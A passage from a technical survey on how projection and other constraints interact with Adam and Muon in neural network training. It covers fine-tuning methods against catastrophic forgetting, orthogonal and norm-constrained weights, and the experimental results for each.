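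Mahadevan, Liu and colleagues prove this in *Proximal Reinforcement Learning* (2014) for *natural gradient* methods, which multiply the gradient by a full matrix instead of a diagonal one. They wanted to keep a robot's or medical device's control settings inside a region known to be safe. In a two-variable example, Euclidean projection led to a suboptimal point. If the feasible set were only the segment between that point and the right answer, Euclidean projection would lead to the worst point of the segment.

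Melchior, Joseph and Moolekamp (2019), in *Proximal Adam*, describe the result of an ordinary projection after Adam as "feasible but not optimal". They compute the metric projection by repeating ordinary ones. If $\hat w$ is the point that Adam proposes, they start at $z = \hat w$ and repeat

$$z \leftarrow \Pi_S\!\left(z - \frac{1}{\max_j \sqrt{v_j}}\,\sqrt{v} \odot (z - \hat w)\right)$$

where $\odot$ multiplies coordinate by coordinate. When every entry only had to be nonnegative, about two rounds were enough. When the entries of each row also had to sum to one, it took more, because changing one entry affects the others.

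If each weight has its own limits, the metric and Euclidean projections agree, because clipping gives the nearest point whatever the values of $\sqrt{v_i}$. The method for editing facts in BERT uses such limits, so they are safe to combine with Adam. For a unit vector, the metric projection has entries $\sqrt{v_i}\,z_i/(\sqrt{v_i} + \mu)$, and a one-dimensional search finds the $\mu$ that makes the length one. There is generally no such formula for orthogonal matrices.

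The choice of projection also affects what researchers can prove. *Adapt or Forget* (Sahu, Hogan and colleagues, 2026) analyses Adam on losses that change over time. Its result for general smooth losses uses metric projection. Its results with Euclidean projection assume that the minimum lies inside the feasible set. The gradient is zero at such a minimum, so it has no component normal to the boundary that Adam's rescaling could turn along the boundary.

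### What Adam remembers

Projecting the weights leaves $m$ unchanged. Suppose the loss is $(x-2)^2$ and a projection has held $x$ at its limit of 1 for a long time. The gradient there is $-2$, so $m$ has settled at $-2$. If the loss now changes to $x^2$, the gradient at $x = 1$ becomes 2. With $\beta_1 = 0.9$, after $k$ steps

$$m = 2 - 4 \times 0.9^k$$

which stays negative for six steps. During that time, Adam keeps pushing $x$ against the limit and the projection keeps pushing it back. Only on the seventh step does $x$ begin to move inwards.

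Sahu and colleagues find a similar effect in theory. When the best solution moves, outdated values of $m$ and fluctuations in $v$ both increase the bound on Adam's distance from it. In their experiments, stochastic gradient descent did better than Adam when this movement dominated and worse when noise dominated. A larger $\epsilon$ makes Adam less sensitive to changes in $v$, but it can also slow Adam's response. These results probably apply to constrained training too, because a Lagrange multiplier changes the loss at every step, but they did not test that case.

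The second moment, $v$, decays much more slowly than the first, $m$. Suppose a weight's gradients usually have size 1, and a sudden violation produces one penalty gradient of size 100. With $\beta_2 = 0.999$, $v$ jumps from 1 to 11, and Adam divides the gradients that follow by 3.3. After 50 steps, the violation has almost no effect on $m$. After 700 steps, $v$ is still about 6, and the weight's updates are about 40% of their usual size, for the main task as well as the constraint. This slowdown occurs with penalties and multipliers because their gradients pass through Adam, but a projection applied to the weights afterwards never enters $v$.

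The evidence that shortening Adam's memory helps is mixed. In one of their matrix-factorization problems, Melchior and colleagues saw the loss oscillate with large steps. Lowering the betas to about 0.5 and 0.8 reduced the oscillation for two variants of Adam, but not for Adam itself.

### Momentum and growing weights

Momentum also lengthens weight vectors whose length doesn't affect the network's output, such as those followed by a normalization layer. As with weight normalization, the gradient is perpendicular to such a vector, so a plain gradient step increases the vector's squared length only by the squared length of the step. Momentum increases it more, because the steps from older gradients point partly outwards once the vector has turned.

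Heo, Chun and colleagues (2020), in *AdamP*, calculate the effect. If momentum $\beta$ multiplies the old average and all updates have the same length, the squared length grows faster than it would without momentum by a factor that approaches

$$1 + \frac{2\beta}{1 - \beta}$$

which is 19 for $\beta = 0.9$. The ten thousand sideways steps that took a unit vector to length 1.41 in an earlier example would take it to about 4.5 with momentum. Learning therefore slows down earlier than the learning-rate schedule intends.

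Heo and colleagues remove the outward part of the update after Adam has rescaled it:

$$q = p - \hat w\,(\hat w^\top p), \qquad p = \frac{m}{\sqrt{v}}, \qquad \hat w = \frac{w}{\|w\|}$$

Their optimizer, AdamP, then steps along $-q$. It does this only for vectors whose gradient is nearly perpendicular to the weights, which it checks at each step. Because the vector's length doesn't matter to the network, the projection changes how far the vector turns but not the direction. Projecting after the rescaling is safe here because the gradient has no normal part that Adam could turn into a tangential one. AdamP improved results on 13 benchmarks in vision, language and audio, and added 8% to the training time of an image classifier. It slows the growth of the vector's length but doesn't stop it, so keeping the length fixed would still require a retraction.

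Weight decay counteracts the growth until the two balance. *Rotational Equilibrium* (2023) finds that under AdamW, neither the vector's length at this balance nor the angle it then turns per step depends on the size of the gradients. Under Adam with L2 regularization, both do, so some neurons turn faster than others. The paper suggests this difference may be why AdamW works better.

### Sharing the second moment, or resetting it

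Averaging $v$ across weights makes their rescaling factors equal. In the two-weight example, the average is 50.5, and the gradient $(1, -1)$ becomes $(0.14, -0.14)$, which is still tangent. With equal factors, the Euclidean and metric projections are also the same, so projecting afterwards no longer leads to a wrong stopping point. Averaging also dilutes violation spikes. In a row of 1,000 weights, the spike of size 100 would raise the shared $v$ from 1 to only 1.01. However, Adam can no longer adapt its step to each weight. In the two-weight example, the first weight moves at 14% of its former speed.

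*Subspace Networks* (Ramasinghe, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2025) uses this remedy in language models with up to 8 billion parameters. It trains them across computers with slow internet connections, and reduces the traffic about a hundredfold by keeping the rows of certain matrices in a shared subspace with 40 dimensions instead of 4,096. Ordinary Adam rescales the entries of a row by different amounts, which pushes the row out of the subspace. Averaging $v$ along each row keeps the row inside because all its entries are then multiplied by the same number. Weight decay also multiplies the whole row by one number, so it keeps the row inside too.

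A 640-million-parameter model trained this way reached a perplexity of 12.53, compared with 12.61 for an unconstrained model, so the constraint and the coarser rescaling together did no visible harm. The method covers only one of the two types of constrained matrix. The other still needs a projection at every step, which takes about 1% as long as a forward pass.

How widely to share $v$ depends on the constraint. One value per row is enough if each row must stay in a subspace or keep its own length. The whole matrix needs a single value if the rows must also stay perpendicular to each other, because scaling their updates by different factors would tilt them towards each other.

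Resetting Adam's state after a large correction removes outdated information, but it has side effects. Setting $m$ and $v$ to zero and restarting the bias correction makes the next step behave like the first step of training, so it is generally not tangent even if the gradient was. Without restarting the bias correction, the step is about three times as large. Resetting only $m$ disrupts the next step less, because $v$ still holds a reasonable scale for each weight, but $v$ also retains the spikes from old violations. Resetting everything at every step would turn Adam into the sign-based rule, for which Euclidean projection could stop anywhere between $-1$ and $1$ in the example.

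## Projecting before or after the optimizer: evidence from fine-tuning

Training a network on a new task often ruins its performance on tasks it had already learned. We can treat preventing this *catastrophic forgetting* as a constraint problem in which the invariant is the network's old behaviour. Because Adam's rescaling does not commute with projection, the result depends on whether we project the gradient before Adam or the update after it. Two studies from October 2026 compared these orders in language-model fine-tuning. Chavan and colleagues got better results by projecting after Adam, while Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Constrained Updates Still Forget*, got better results by projecting before it.

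### Older methods: a penalty and several projections

Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, proposed *elastic weight consolidation* (EWC), a quadratic penalty that ties each weight to the value it had after the old task:

$$L_{\text{new}}(w) + \frac{\rho}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(w_i - w_i^{\text{old}})^2$$

The factor $F_i$ measures how important weight $i$ is to the old task. It is an average of squared gradients, and near a minimum it approximates the curvature of the old loss. Suppose a weight's old value was 0, the new task's loss is $\frac{1}{2}(w_i-1)^2$, and $\rho = 1$. The weight then settles at $1/(1+F_i)$, which is 0.1 for an important weight with $F_i = 9$ and 0.91 for an unimportant one with $F_i = 0.1$.

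Kirkpatrick and colleagues trained a network on a series of digit-recognition tasks, each with the pixels shuffled in a different fixed order. An equal penalty on every weight reduced forgetting but left the network too little freedom to learn the next task. EWC reduced forgetting and still let the network learn. On sets of ten Atari games, an agent with EWC learned to play several games, while an agent without it never learned to play more than one at a time. A 2025 replication by Loke, Quadri and colleagues, also titled *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, confirmed that EWC reduces forgetting and found that it slightly slows new learning.

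In *Orthogonal Gradient Descent for Continual Learning*, Farajtabar, Azizan and colleagues (2019) used a projection instead of EWC's penalty. After each task, they stored the gradients of the network's outputs on 200 examples. They then made each new gradient perpendicular to all the stored ones, so that a step along it would leave those outputs unchanged to first order. They did not store gradients of the loss, because these are close to zero on examples the network already fits well.

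After five shuffled-digit tasks, accuracy on the first task was 79.5% with this method, 64.5% with EWC and 60.6% with no protection. A network trained on all the tasks together reached 93.2%. The stored gradients describe the network at the end of the old task, so they become less accurate as the weights move. Large learning rates made the method worse. Farajtabar and colleagues used plain stochastic gradient descent, for which projecting before or after the optimizer makes no difference.

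*Gradient Projection Memory for Continual Learning* (2021) stores the main directions of each layer's old inputs and removes them from new gradients. If a layer computes $Wx$, any change with $\Delta W x = 0$ leaves its output for $x$ unchanged, however large the change. The related method Adam-NSCL restricts updates to input directions that the old tasks hardly used, which *LibContinual* (2025) describes as the directions with the smallest singular values. According to Ma and colleagues, Adam-NSCL projects Adam's updates rather than the gradients, so projection was already in use both before and after the optimizer.

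In *Balancing Stability and Plasticity through Advanced Null Space in Continual Learning* (2022), Adam-NSCL's final average accuracy on three image benchmarks was about 4 to 7 points higher than EWC's, but both methods forgot roughly the same amount. The projection's advantage therefore came mainly from learning the new tasks better.

Projection also limits new learning. *Two Complementary Perspectives to Continual Learning* (2023) points out that each new task must be learned in a smaller remaining subspace, and that these methods struggle when different tasks have similar inputs. They struggle because a linear layer's gradient on one example is a multiple of that example's input, so if the old and new inputs share most of their directions, projection removes most of the gradient. *Continual Learning with Scaled Gradient Projection* (2023) relaxes the constraint by allowing smaller steps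 along the protected directions, and reports better learning of new tasks.

### Subspace Tuning

All these methods need data from the old tasks, but people who fine-tune a language model rarely have its original training data. Chavan and colleagues' *Subspace Tuning* needs only the weights. It uses the two-sided projection from the first section, which removes everything involving the weight matrix's top singular directions from each change $\Delta W$.

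The projection has to act on both sides because a change to the matrix maps input directions to output directions, and either can be protected or free. Only the part that maps free inputs to free outputs leaves the protected singular values and directions unchanged. Chavan and colleagues usually protect 99% of the directions. In a square matrix, that leaves 1% of the input directions and 1% of the output directions free, so the allowed change has one ten-thousandth of the matrix's degrees of freedom.

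The toy test from the first section involved training Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, for 60 Adam steps on eight short completions, such as the capital of France. Every version learned these almost perfectly. The measure of damage was the rise in loss on four unrelated sentences, from an initial value of about 2.81.

| What they projected | Rise in loss on unrelated sentences | Share of the weight change in protected directions |
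|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 13.0 | 98% |
| The gradient, before Adam | 0.72 | 69% |
| The gradient and the applied update | 3.28 | none |
| Only the applied update | 0.13 | none |

Projecting only the gradient fails to enforce the constraint, since Adam returned most of the change to the protected directions. But this leakage does not explain the damage, because the version with 69% leakage did less harm than the doubly projected version, which had no leakage.

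Chavan and colleagues attribute the difference between the last two rows to step size. When Adam receives only the free part of the gradient, its second moment $v$ is small, and dividing by $\sqrt{v}$ enlarges the step. When it receives the full gradient, $v$ is larger, so the free part of the step stays small. In a square matrix, an update spread evenly over all directions would keep only about 1% of its length after the final projection. The advantage of projecting last may therefore come largely from moving the weights less. Separating this from the effect of the order would require a test with matched step sizes.

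### Larger models, and a penalty on the outputs

The main experiments fine-tuned Qwen3-8B separately on science, finance, pathology and medicine. Chavan and colleagues measured what the model retained with five general benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, programming and following instructions. The averages over the four domains were:

| Method | New-task accuracy | General benchmarks |
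|---|---|---|
| Original model | 71.0% | 81.0% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 75.8% | 37.6% |
| Subspace Tuning | 75.7% | 79.6% |
| Subspace Tuning, refreshed every 10 steps | 79.5% | 74.9% |

Refreshing means recomputing the protected directions from the current weights. This gives the model new directions to learn in, but the constraint no longer exactly protects the original model's directions. Without refreshing, the model kept its general ability, but its accuracy in pathology and medicine, the new skill, ended slightly below the original model's.

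The benefit also depended on the model. In a separate series on science data, models trained with Subspace Tuning lost 8.0 points on the general benchmarks at 1.7 billion parameters but only 0.9 at 8 and 14 billion. On an older model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the method halved the loss of general ability from training on tool use but did not reduce the loss from training on science.

Ordinary fine-tuning might have done better with other settings. Chavan and colleagues used the same learning rate for the paired methods and acknowledge that the best rate may differ between them. When they varied it on the finance task, ordinary fine-tuning scored highest on the new task at the lowest rate.

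Two related methods that protect singular directions, Sculpting and OPLoRA, averaged 54.9% and 63.1% on the general benchmarks with their published settings. OPLoRA trains a small low-rank change between two fixed projections and usually protects only the top 16 to 128 directions. Protecting 99% raised its average to 73.1%, so the amount protected accounts for much of its gap to Subspace Tuning's 79.6%. The rest may come from how the methods scale their steps or from OPLoRA's low-rank restriction.

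Chavan and colleagues also tried a soft penalty on the model's output probabilities. They added a multiple of the *reverse Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, which measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the original's, weighted by the new model's own probabilities. On the finance task:

| Penalty coefficient | New-task accuracy | General benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.4% | 23.6% |
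| 0.001 | 73.4% | 23.2% |
| 0.01 | 71.3% | 21.3% |
| 0.1 | 66.0% | 10.6% |

The original model scored 78.0% on the general benchmarks in this test. On science, the same three nonzero coefficients gave 60% to 64%, and new-task accuracy fell as the coefficient rose. But the penalty applied only to responses in the new task's training data, so it never directly constrained how the model writes programs or answers other questions. These results are evidence against that particular penalty, but only weak evidence about a penalty computed on examples of the old abilities.

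### The opposite result with a half-space constraint

Ma and colleagues constrained updates using examples of the old behaviour. Let $h$ be the gradient of the loss on these examples and $d$ the update that the optimizer proposes. The update may not raise the old loss to first order, so the applied update $u$ must satisfy $h^\top u \le 0$. This condition allows half of all directions, which is why the permitted set is called a *half-space*. The projection is

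$$u = d - \frac{\max(0,\, h^\top d)}{\|h\|^2}\, h$$

It leaves $d$ alone unless the update would raise the old loss.

The experiment used QLoRA to train Mistral-7B-Instruct to label film reviews with the codes A and B. QLoRA freezes the original weights in a compressed format and trains small matrices added to them. Before training, the model correctly answered all 23 prompts that tested its old behaviour, most of which asked it to copy a value in a particular format. It also correctly answered 120 additional prompts under a stricter rule that required the exact answer and nothing after it.

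Ma and colleagues built the constraint from 48 other examples and recomputed its gradient at every step. They used either one constraint on the average loss or four constraints, one each for facts, formatting, translation and arithmetic. Each result below is an average over eight runs.

| Method | 23 old prompts | 120 additional prompts | New task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 5.43% | 3.65% | 92.40% |
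| One constraint, before Adam | 97.83% | 54.58% | 92.00% |
| One constraint, after Adam | 7.07% | 3.65% | 93.20% |
| Four constraints, before Adam | 96.74% | 77.40% | 89.01% |
| Four constraints, after Adam | 70.65% | 24.27% | 93.55% |

Projecting before Adam worked better than projecting after it on both sets of prompts, with one constraint and with four. This is surprising because only projecting after Adam guarantees that the applied update satisfies the constraint. Without protection, forgetting was so severe that 838 of 960 answers to the additional prompts were just the letter A or B.

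Earlier runs showed the same ordering on Mistral, which kept 84.24% of its old answers when the projection came before Adam and 2.72% when it came after. The other two models in those runs, Qwen2.5-7B and OLMo-2-7B, kept at least 96% of their old answers even without protection, so they provide little evidence about which order is better.

The 97.83% also came after a large temporary loss. With one constraint applied before Adam, accuracy on the old prompts fell to 29.89% after 16 steps and was still only 36.96% after 64, so stopping early would have produced a much worse model. Accuracy recovered by step 128.

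### How the old loss rises under a satisfied constraint

Ma and colleagues projected updates after Adam in 64 runs on Mistral and Qwen. All 8,192 updates met the constraint to within a small numerical tolerance, though the projection had to correct 2,815 of Mistral's 4,096. Even so, Mistral kept only 3.80% to 4.35% of its old answers, compared with 3.26% without protection.

They explain this by splitting the change in the old loss into four terms. Let $L$ be the loss on the old behaviour one cares about, $Q$ the loss on the examples used for the constraint, and $h$ the gradient of $Q$ when it was last computed. For a single update $u$,

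$$L(w+u) - L(w) = h^\top u + (\nabla L - \nabla Q)^\top u + (\nabla Q - h)^\top u + r$$

where the gradients of $L$ and $Q$ are those at $w$. The projection controls only the first term. The second is nonzero if the constraint's examples do not fully represent the behaviour. The third appears when $h$ is out of date. The remainder $r$ comes from the curvature of the loss, because a step of finite length does not follow the straight-line approximation.

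On Mistral, with 12 examples and a new gradient at every step, the first term contributed −0.52 to the change in loss on a separate diagnostic set. Unrepresentative examples added 0.46 and the remainder added 0.33, so the loss rose by 0.27. With 48 examples, the total change was about zero, but the model retained only 4.35% of the old answers. The loss on a broader set of old examples still rose by 0.32, and a small average loss does not ensure that every word of an answer stays correct.

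Ma and colleagues also construct an example in which the old loss grows without limit although every update satisfies the constraint exactly. The loss is $\frac{1}{2}\|w\|^2$, and the weights start at $w = (1, 0)$, where the gradient is $h = (1, 0)$. The optimizer repeatedly proposes the update $(b, 0.1)$ with $b > 0$. The projection removes $b$ and leaves $u = (0, 0.1)$, which satisfies $h^\top u = 0$. After eight steps, the weights are at $(1, 0.8)$ and the loss has risen from 0.5 to 0.82.

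If one then recomputes $h$ and repeats the process with everything rotated and scaled to the new position, the loss grows by a factor of 1.64 every eight steps. After 80 steps it is about 141 times its initial value. Recomputing the gradient at every step reduces this to a factor of about 2.2, but the curvature still makes the loss grow. Ma and colleagues prove a matching general bound for the case where the constraint uses the right loss. If the gradient changes by at most $\beta$ times the distance moved, and one recomputes it every $k$ steps, the loss rises by at most

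$$\frac{\beta k}{2} \sum_t \|u_t\|^2$$

Taking shorter steps and recomputing the gradient more often both tighten the bound. But in the Mistral experiments, recomputing the gradient at every step instead of every eighth step did not preserve the model's old answers.

### Why the two studies may disagree

Neither team tested the other's constraint, so any attempt to reconcile their results is an inference. Subspace Tuning removes nearly every direction in each weight matrix, so projecting after Adam shrinks the step considerably. A half-space constraint removes at most one direction out of millions, and four constraints remove at most four, so the new task's update stays nearly full size.

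The constraints also differ in what they guarantee. If Subspace Tuning's protected directions are not refreshed, any sum of permitted updates is also permitted, so the protected part of each matrix never changes. A half-space constraint is based only on how the old loss behaves near the current weights, so a series of updates can satisfy it at every step and still end where the old loss is much higher.

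Adam's rescaling may explain why projecting first helped with the half-space. If Adam acts first, as in the previous section's example, it can turn some of the gradient's forbidden component into movement that the constraint allows, which a later projection does not remove. This movement still comes from a gradient that conflicted with the old behaviour, and over many steps it could cause damage through curvature or on behaviours that the 48 examples miss. Projecting first also keeps the conflicting component out of Adam's running averages.

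A single-step test by Ma and colleagues fits the idea that the damage builds up over time. They started from saved states of unprotected runs and took one step with each method. With one constraint, the loss on old examples fell by 0.0123 when they projected before Adam and by 0.0151 when they projected after. Projecting after was therefore slightly better for one step, although projecting before gave better final results. The order seems to matter through its effects on later steps, but the test does not show whether these effects come from Adam's memory or from the different weights that training reaches.

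The two studies also trained different parameters and measured forgetting differently. A direct test would apply both constraints in both orders to the same model, with matched update sizes. Until someone runs that test, the order that worked for one constraint is only weak evidence about which order will work for the other.

### Replaying old examples

*Replay* mixes examples of the old behaviour into the new training data. This is the weighted sum described earlier, $L_{\text{new}} + \rho L_{\text{old}}$, with $\rho$ fixed. In Ma and colleagues' main comparison, old examples made up about 10% of the training data. The model kept 97.83% of its answers to the 23 old prompts and 73.96% of those to the additional ones, and reached 93.80% on the new task. In the related study, even 2% replay preserved 84.24% of the old answers.

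Replay has an advantage that a half-space constraint lacks. The constraint only blocks updates that would raise the old loss, whereas replay actively lowers it. If $D$ contains Adam's rescaling factors, held fixed, and $g$ is the current gradient of the old loss, adding replay changes the old loss to first order by

$$-\eta\rho\; g^\top D\, g$$

which is negative unless $g$ is zero. Replay also computes this gradient at the current weights, so it can repair damage from earlier steps. The timing still matters. When Ma and colleagues saved all the old examples for the second half of training, Mistral's final accuracy on the old prompts was almost the same, but its loss on old examples had at one point risen by about 1.0. With evenly spaced replay, it never rose above its starting level at any of the recorded steps.

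Fine-tuning Mistral on three tasks in turn shows how these methods protect skills learned earlier in fine-tuning. The model learned to classify news, then to judge sentiment, then to extract data. The table gives accuracy on the first two tasks, measured just after Mistral learned each one and again after the third, averaged over two runs.

| Method | News | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 82.0% → 55.5% | 95.3% → 78.1% |
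| EWC | 82.0% → 53.9% | 93.8% → 78.1% |
| OPLoRA | 85.9% → 74.2% | 93.0% → 70.3% |
| Replay | 82.0% → 81.3% | 93.8% → 92.2% |

OPLoRA preserved its protected directions almost perfectly, but it chose them from the original weights, before the model learned either task. Subspace Tuning with refreshing retained newly learned skills in Chavan and colleagues' own sequences, so this weakness may not apply to every subspace method. EWC did not help here, though Ma and colleagues used a single untuned coefficient.

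Replay sometimes made the model lose more of its answers to the additional prompts. When the new task was to describe sentiment in a full sentence, the unprotected model kept 99.4% of these answers, and replay lowered this to 90.4%. When the new task was data extraction, replay lowered it from 97.9% to 75.2%. In both cases, replay improved results on the 23 original prompts. Some of the lost answers had the right content in the wrong form, but others were wrong. Replay also requires examples of what it is meant to preserve, and Chavan and colleagues consider it infeasible to reconstruct a representative sample of everything a large language model learned in pretraining.

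## Orthogonal weights: what exact constraints gained

Multiplying a vector by an orthogonal matrix leaves its length unchanged. This is useful in deep networks because training computes the gradient for early layers by multiplying by the weight matrix of every later layer in turn. If each layer shrank the gradient by 10%, only about 0.003% would remain after a hundred layers, and if each stretched it by 10%, it would grow almost 14,000-fold. The problem is most severe in recurrent networks, which apply the same matrix at every time step.

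*Unitary Evolution Recurrent Neural Networks* (2015) proposed using orthogonal matrices, or their complex-valued counterparts, to address exploding and vanishing gradients. Each step of backpropagation multiplies the gradient by the weight matrix $W$ and the derivatives $D$ of the activation function, so its norm is multiplied by at most $\|D\|_2\,\|W\|_2$. If $W$ is orthogonal, $\|W\|_2 = 1$, and for common activation functions $\|D\|_2$ is at most one. The gradient therefore cannot explode, though it can still vanish because $D$ may shrink it.

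### Looser constraints in recurrent networks

Vorontsov, Trabelsi and colleagues (2017), in *On orthogonality and learning recurrent networks with long term dependencies*, tested how strict the constraint should be. They wrote the recurrent matrix as $W = USV^\top$, kept $U$ and $V$ orthogonal with Cayley steps, and computed the singular values from free variables $p_i$:

$$s_i = 1 + 2m\,\big(\sigma(p_i) - \tfrac{1}{2}\big)$$

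Here $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, so every singular value stays between $1-m$ and $1+m$. When the margin $m$ is 0, the matrix is exactly orthogonal. The table gives accuracy on handwritten digits read one pixel at a time, and next-character prediction error on English sentences, in bits per character (lower is better).

| Margin $m$ | Digits | Sentences up to 75 characters | Sentences up to 300 characters |
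|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77.2% | 2.16 | 2.20 |
| 0.01 | 85.5% | 2.16 | 2.20 |
| 0.1 | 94.1% | 2.12 | 2.24 |
| 1 | 93.8% | 2.06 | 2.36 |
| No limit, orthogonal start | 93.2% | 2.06 | 2.34 |
| No limit, ordinary random start | 66.7% | 2.08 | 2.34 |

On the digits, starting with an orthogonal matrix helped a lot, but keeping it exactly orthogonal hurt. On the longer sentences, strict constraints did best. The effect of the constraint also depended on length in a test of pure memory, in which the network had to repeat ten symbols after a long run of blanks. Wider margins sped up learning for delays of up to 1,000 steps. At 10,000 steps, margins above 0.001 slowed it down, and an unconstrained network never learned the task.

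The poor result on digits probably came more from the activation function than from exactness. These networks used tanh, which shrinks its input, and when the singular values were free to move, they rose to about 1.05 on average. When Vorontsov and colleagues multiplied the input to tanh by 1.05, the exactly orthogonal network nearly matched the best result. With an activation function that preserves length, networks did equally well at every margin on a version of the task with shuffled pixels. The constraint was meant to make the whole step preserve length, but it covered only the matrix. Lezcano-Casado and Martínez-Rubio's exactly orthogonal networks later beat all these results on the unshuffled digits, although their best network was larger.

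### Penalties that fade during training

Bansal, Chen and Wang (2018), in *Can We Gain More from Orthogonality Regularizations in Training Deep CNNs?*, compared soft orthogonality penalties in image classifiers. The simplest was the squared Frobenius norm of $W^\top W - I$. The best-performing penalty, SRIP, used the spectral norm of the same matrix, so it acted only on the direction in which the squared stretch of $W$ was furthest from one. They estimated this norm with two rounds of power iteration, which added almost nothing to the running time.

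They also phased out the penalties by lowering the coefficient in stages, from a starting value between 0.1 and 0.2 to zero after 120 passes through the data. The table gives error rates on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 for a 28-layer network trained for 200 passes. The hard constraint is an earlier method that keeps groups of filters exactly orthogonal.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 4.16% | 20.50% |
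| Frobenius penalty, faded | 3.76% | 18.56% |
| SRIP, faded | 3.60% | 18.19% |
| SRIP, not faded | 3.93% | 19.09% |
| Penalty on the largest singular value only | 3.93% | 19.08% |
| Hard orthogonality constraint | 3.73% | 18.76% |

Bansal and colleagues conclude that their soft penalty, SRIP, beats the hard constraint, but it did so only when faded. Without fading, it did worse than the hard constraint and no better than the penalty on the largest singular value, which doesn't make anything perpendicular. The hard constraint's results come from a separate paper, so small differences between the two methods may reflect other training details. Still, the results suggest that orthogonality helped mainly early in training, and that part of the gain came from limiting how much the matrices could stretch their inputs.

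### Separating row length from perpendicular rows

An orthogonality constraint fixes the length of each row, makes the rows perpendicular and removes about half of a square matrix's degrees of freedom. Simply comparing a constrained network with an unconstrained one does not show which of these effects caused a difference in performance.

Hu and colleagues designed their November 2026 study to separate them. They split each weight matrix into blocks of $d$ rows and wrote each block as

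$$W_k = D_k Q_k, \qquad Q_k Q_k^\top = I$$

where the diagonal matrix $D_k$ gives every row its own learned length. With $d = 1$, each row's direction moves on its own sphere and nothing relates one row to another. Increasing $d$ makes the rows within a block perpendicular but leaves the treatment of row lengths unchanged. They trained language models on up to 198 billion tokens (pieces of text), tuned the learning rates of the main methods separately, and used three random seeds for almost every setting. These are the final losses after training on 40 tokens per parameter:

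| Method | 360 million parameters | 1.3 billion | 3.1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muon, tuned | 2.475 | 2.197 | 2.036 |
| Muon with Hyperball | 2.469 | 2.191 | 2.031 |
| Separate spheres, $d = 1$ | 2.462 | 2.184 | 2.024 |
| $d = 8$ | 2.463 | – | – |
| $d = 32$ | 2.467 | 2.186 | 2.025 |
| $d = 256$ | 2.499 | 2.199 | – |
| $d = 1{,}024$ | 2.617 | 2.241 | – |

Putting each row on its own sphere improved on tuned Muon at every size. At 360 million parameters, Muon would have needed roughly a sixth more training steps to close the gap. Also making rows perpendicular within blocks of 8 made no measurable difference, and large blocks were clearly worse. In longer runs of the smallest model, at about 154 tokens per parameter, the 95% interval rules out a gain of more than 0.0003 from blocks of 8.

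One reason may be that the rows were already almost perpendicular, which left little to gain. Random directions in a space with 1,024 dimensions have an average absolute cosine of 0.025, and the trained rows of the $d = 1$ model had an average of 0.030 within groups of 32. *Muown* (Lion, Hübler and colleagues, 2026) reports a compatible result. It splits a matrix's spectral norm into a factor for the lengths of its rows and a factor for how closely the rows align. Under Muon without weight decay, the row lengths caused the spectral norm to keep growing, while the alignment stayed under control. The paper's optimizer, which trains the row lengths as separate variables, improved on Muon in models from 124 million to 2.7 billion parameters.

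Better-conditioned matrices did not help either. With $d = 32$, the typical ratio of the largest to the smallest singular value in a 32-row block fell from 1.54 to 1.30, but the loss rose.

The lost degrees of freedom explain part of the harm. Hu and colleagues restored them by replacing $D_k$ with a symmetric matrix with positive eigenvalues, which can also mix the rows of a block. At $d = 32$, this brought the loss to within 0.001 of the $d = 1$ model at all three sizes. But it did so by undoing the constraint, since the effective rows were no longer perpendicular and their average absolute cosine rose to 0.052. At $d = 1{,}024$, the smallest model's loss was still 2.547 with the new matrix. A triangular factor is just as flexible but recovered less of the lost performance, so the training path must also matter.

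None of the fourteen variants tried, including manifold Muon, reliably beat $d = 1$ when used throughout the network. One variant, symmetric factors, helped when used only for the query and key matrices, which determine how strongly each token attends to the others. It lowered the loss by 0.0046 at 360 million parameters, 0.0011 at 1.3 billion and 0.0007 at 3.1 billion.

The gain from the spheres also depended on the optimizer. Weight normalization, which divides each row by its length inside the network, can represent exactly the same models, but when trained with Muon it achieved only 0.0055 of the 0.0131 improvement at 360 million parameters. Learning the row lengths accounted for about half of the full improvement, since fixing every row at length one gave a loss of 2.468. Hu and colleagues cite concurrent work that attributes most of the advantage of fixed norms over weight decay to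 the effective learning rate, which may explain part of the other half.

### Constraining the size of a whole matrix

*Demystifying Manifold Constraints in LLM Pre-training* (An, Li et al., 2026) constrains only the size of each weight matrix. Its optimizer, MACRO, keeps either the matrix's Frobenius norm or its spectral norm fixed. At each step, MACRO makes the momentum tangent to the constraint surface, evens out the momentum's singular values as Muon does, scales the step to a fixed fraction of the matrix's norm, and then rescales the matrix to restore that norm.

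In the first test, a model with 330 million parameters was trained without the standard learnable normalization layers. Muon diverged at the highest learning rate, 0.03, while both versions of MACRO stayed stable at every rate. The best losses were 2.739 with the spectral constraint, 2.758 with the Frobenius constraint and 2.813 with Muon. The constraint can therefore partly replace normalization, but not entirely, because the modified model still normalized its queries, keys and several other activations without learnable scales. In the standard architecture, the size of the norm hardly mattered. Increasing it fivefold in a 600-million-parameter model changed perplexity by less than 0.3%, because the normalization layers compensated.

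Weight decay became redundant, changing MACRO's loss by at most 0.001. Under the Frobenius constraint, if decay multiplies the weights by $1 - \eta\lambda$ before the step, rescaling restores their length, and decay's only remaining effect is to enlarge the step by a factor of $1/(1 - \eta\lambda)$. For $\eta = 0.01$ and $\lambda = 0.1$, the increase is 0.1%. The constraint also makes each step, from the start of training, turn the matrix by an angle of about $\eta$, whereas weight decay takes time to reach a steady angle.

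The largest difference appeared when An and colleagues stored the weights, gradients and optimizer state in bfloat16 instead of 32-bit format:

| Optimizer | Rise in loss, 240 million parameters | Rise in loss, 600 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Muon | 1.147 | 0.939 |
| MACRO, Frobenius norm | 0.017 | 0.024 |
| MACRO, spectral norm | 0.032 | 0.048 |

Rounding to bfloat16 erases any change smaller than a threshold between 1/510 and 1/256 of the weight, depending on the weight's value. This rounding erased Muon's weight decay, so its weights kept growing while its updates stayed the same size. After about 2,500 steps, one matrix had a Frobenius norm of about 129 and received updates of about 0.32, or 1/400 of its size. Rounding then erased many of the individual changes.

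MACRO keeps this ratio equal to the learning rate under the Frobenius constraint. If weights and updates behave like independent Gaussian variables, the share of the update that survives is

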